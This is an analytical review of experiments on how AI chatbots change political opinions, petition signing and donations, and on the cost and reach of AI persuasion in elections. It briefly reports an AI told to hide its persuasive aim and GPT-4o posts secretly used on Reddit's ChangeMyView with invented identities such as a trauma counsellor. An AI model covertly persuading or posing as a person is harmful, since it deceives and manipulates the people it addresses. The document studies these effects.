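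Opinions about candidates seem to behave more like opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AIs that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The conversations increased support for the favoured candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this remained more than a month later. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argue that this is a reason not to dismiss the initial shifts as volatile and inconsequential. It does show that the shifts were not entirely volatile, but the remaining change was about one point or less, and its persistence alone doesn't show whether a change that small has consequences.

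The similarity to the 36% and 42% in the levers study is encouraging, because the two studies covered different countries and different kinds of opinion. However, they are not fully independent, since Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both.

Effects on broader attitudes have varied even more. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a conversation designed to make people more aware that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, 102% of the initial effect remained after two weeks, though that is too short a period to compare with the political follow-ups. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports that a single chatbot conversation reduced hostility between parties only in the short term.

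### Repeated conversations

All these political follow-ups measured the effect of one conversation about an issue, but someone who uses a chatbot every day might return to the same question many times. If each conversation left a lasting change of 1.9 pp and these changes added up, five conversations would leave a change of 9.5 pp. But if the AI mostly repeated arguments the person had already heard, later conversations might only bring back the temporary part of the effect, and the lasting change could stay close to 2 pp. People might also tire of the arguments or hear the opposite case from another AI.

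Hackenburg and colleagues name whether repeated conversations make opinion changes last longer as a question for future work. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* suggests that a lasting reduction in hostility may require repeated exposure. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some of the data needed to study repetition, with more than 30,000 conversational turns from 770 Italian adults who took part in four waves of persuasive conversations with AI. A direct test would randomly assign people to have one, several or no conversations about the same issue and then survey them all months later. None of the experiments by Hackenburg's group has done this.

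## From changed opinions to actions and elections

Even a lasting change of opinion has no effect on an election unless people act on it. People may change their answer on a survey and do nothing about it. They may do something easy, like signing a petition, but still vote as they would have anyway. And people who are paid to talk to an AI in a study may differ from the voters a campaign needs to reach, most of whom may never have such a conversation. Hackenburg's group has good evidence on whether people act, but much less on voting or on the wider public.

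### Signing petitions

For the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran one experiment in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and another in March 2026 with 9,950. Software assigned each participant one of eight real UK petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition, farm pigs and asylum seekers' right to work. An AI then tried to persuade the participant to sign it, having been instructed not to reveal this aim. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

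Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition and clicked the button. The signatures went to the real petitions.

| What participants did | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
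| Directed charity money to the petition's organization, not an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

*Differences from the control group.*

The effect on signing is large and appeared in both experiments. The clicking result is fragile because it loses statistical significance without the petition on child poverty. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments on petition signing and found that their own effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier studies varied a great deal.

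The second experiment's new persuasion strategies can't fully explain its larger effect. Both experiments included the same instructions telling the AI to give facts about the issue, and these raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. Some of the increase probably came from the newer models, the changed list of petitions or the different participants.

### Do changed opinions lead to action?

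If the AI got people to sign by changing their opinion of the petition, the set-ups that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

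On their own, these correlations are weak evidence. With only 15 data points, the correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5. With eight, the correlation of 0.18 has an interval of about −0.6 to 0.8. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong positive link or a negative one. Each effect is also estimated with error, which pushes the correlations towards zero. Because the correlations compare set-ups, they don't show whether an individual who changed their mind was more likely to sign.

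The comparison of instructions is more convincing, since each was randomly assigned to about 1,000 people. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of any strategy, although it was among the best for changing opinions. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Even the worst strategy had more than two-thirds of the effect of the best, so an operator who wants signatures loses fairly little by choosing a weaker one.

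This limits what we can infer about behaviour from the levers study. The instruction that changed opinions most may be a poor choice for a campaign that wants people to act. It may not even work for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same information prompt had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade, and that it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive.

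Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Supporters' limited room to move up the opinion scale did not explain the difference. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which wins over opponents, from mobilization, which gets existing supporters to act. A seven-minute conversation with the AI seems to do some of both, but largely to different people.

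That would explain why signing rose by 19.7 points in the second experiment while support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Many people probably agreed with the petition beforehand and needed prompting to sign. Some may also have signed because the AI had just asked them to and refusing felt awkward. Human canvassers benefit from the same awkwardness, and the signatures are still real, but they are a poor guide to what people would do alone a week later.

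### Giving money

In the last experiment of the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI could raise more money than professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI about something non-political, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

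The AI raised the share of the £1 bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). These increases are about 21p and 7p per person. The researchers had told the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves. In the petition study, they had distinguished this kind of information from facts about the issue itself.

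The result is good evidence that an AI can get people to give up money, but the sums were tiny. Linch (2026), a writer for the research organization Forethought, argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the researchers overstate the result because donations of less than a pound may not tell us much about real giving. AppcoUK's donors gave about £36 each on average, presumably out of their own money, while participants in the experiment were deciding what to do with a pound they had just been given. The effect on a second such decision had also disappeared a few months later.

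### From a signature to a vote

People can sign a petition in a minute, right after the conversation, with the form already on the screen, whereas they vote on a fixed day, in private, perhaps weeks after any conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions they measured as relatively undemanding and call for tests of more consequential ones. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues say that an AI's persuasiveness may differ when people are choosing a candidate.

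The experiments by Lin and colleagues come closer to measuring votes, because their AIs argued for candidates during real campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effect in the US, 2 to 3 points, was much smaller than the effects on policy opinions in the levers study. People usually know more about a presidential candidate than about a policy they rarely think of, and many are loyal to a party. But the experiments measured the preferences people reported rather than their votes.

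If AI mainly gets sympathetic people to act, a campaign might influence an election more easily by using it to turn out supporters than to convert opponents. But none of the experiments by Hackenburg's group measured turnout, and supporters who will sign a web form may still not vote.

### How many people would have the conversation?

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that paying participants gave the AI "a degree of captive attention", which it may not get elsewhere. In the levers study, they doubted that many people would choose to sustain long, demanding political discussions with an AI when so much else competes for their attention. They also said there may be psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. If so, better models might not make each conversation much more persuasive, and the number of conversations would matter even more.

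Tappin makes a general version of this argument in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). The total effect of a message is roughly the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each person. The number of people varies far more than the average effect. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

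If a typical message reaches 10,000 people and changes their opinion by one point on average, tripling its persuasiveness has the same total effect as reaching another 20,000 people. The same typical message, if it reached a million people, would have over thirty times the total effect of either. By this standard, the AI's advantage in the expert study was modest. Its immediate effect on opinions was less than twice that of the human persuaders, and its effect on donations was just over three times that of the canvassers.

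An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a campaign no longer needs a person for each one, but voters still have to agree to talk. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how hard it is to get voters to agree. They start from the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that nearly all research on AI persuasion covers only acceptance.

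To measure acceptance, the researchers compared Claude with videos of people arguing for the same policies, including real campaign advertisements. Neither was consistently more persuasive. In the first experiment, each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

To study reception, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with the AI. In one campaign they offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Judging by the transcripts, people recruited through Meta were also less willing to engage than those from Prolific. Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost per person persuaded.

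| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| AI, participants from Meta, unpaid | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| AI, participants from Meta, paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| AI, participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The AI looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assume that its full effect would carry over to real life, but almost none of a video advertisement's would. They asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%, instead of the median, 14%. With the median, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 pp and its cost about $7 per person persuaded, so the AI would be seven to ten times more expensive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the AI.

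They also call each persuaded person a "vote", although they measured support for one immigration policy. Someone can come to favour cheaper tuition for immigrants and still vote for a candidate who opposes it, so the cost of an actual vote could be much higher.

Newer AI models do better in this comparison. In August 2025, in the first experiment of their benchmarking study, Chen and colleagues found that four AI models raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, though the video's figure came from the earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the participants. These gains are substantial, but an effect one and a half or two times as large would not offset a sevenfold difference in cost.

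### A worked example

The effect of AI persuasion on a whole electorate depends on how many voters talk to the AI. Suppose 2% of a country's voters each have one conversation about a policy with an AI as persuasive as those in the expert study, and respond as the paid participants did. The immediate effect in that study was 12.9 points, so average agreement across the electorate would rise by 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points. About ten months later, when 1.9 points of the effect remain, the rise would be 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.04 points. For the average to be one full point higher at ten months, 53% of all voters would need to have talked to the AI.

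Neither 0.26 nor 0.04 is a share of the vote, and nobody has measured how many votes a point of agreement is worth.

A campaign would also have reason to hold its conversations in the final week before an election rather than ten months earlier, because more of the effect would remain when people vote. It could concentrate on the few districts where the race is close, since a shift too small to notice nationally could decide one of them. But the opposing campaign could do the same with its own AI, and the two efforts might largely cancel out. A conversation may also replace an advertisement or a canvasser's visit that would have had some effect anyway, so the net gain may be smaller than the conversation's full effect.

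### Is AI persuasion visible outside experiments?

Several commentators doubt that AI's success in experiments carries over to politics. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, writes that persuasiveness is "the 'easy' part". In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly forecasts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

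Linch thinks current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding the attention of a mass audience. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects.

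This is a reasonable argument against the idea that AI can talk large numbers of people into anything, but a much weaker one against the effects that Hackenburg's group has measured. In the worked example, 2% of all voters talk to an AI, and the electorate's average opinion moves by a quarter of a point at most, which is too little for any opinion poll to distinguish from ordinary noise. So one would expect no visible effect whether AI persuasion does nothing outside the laboratory or works just as well there on the few people it reaches.

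Some evidence also comes from outside paid surveys. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, with posts written by GPT-4o. The accounts appear to have changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's human users, sometimes by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. Nobody paid the other users to read these posts, but people go to the forum to have their opinions challenged, so the researchers did not need to win their attention. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks its deceptions make it more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie.

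Tappin's argument is also less reassuring if persuasion happens in a chatbot that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and cite research in which such exchanges shifted political views. The company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience that a campaign would have to find. The researchers warn that AI developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

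Campaigns may overcome part of the attention problem by sending text messages. They already send billions of texts in each US election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite an NPR report from July 2026 and a vendor's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A text reaches people who would never open a chatbot to discuss politics, but it becomes a conversation only if they reply. A campaign could test whether texting this way wins votes by messaging a randomly chosen part of its list and comparing that group's turnout and voting intentions with those of the people it left out.
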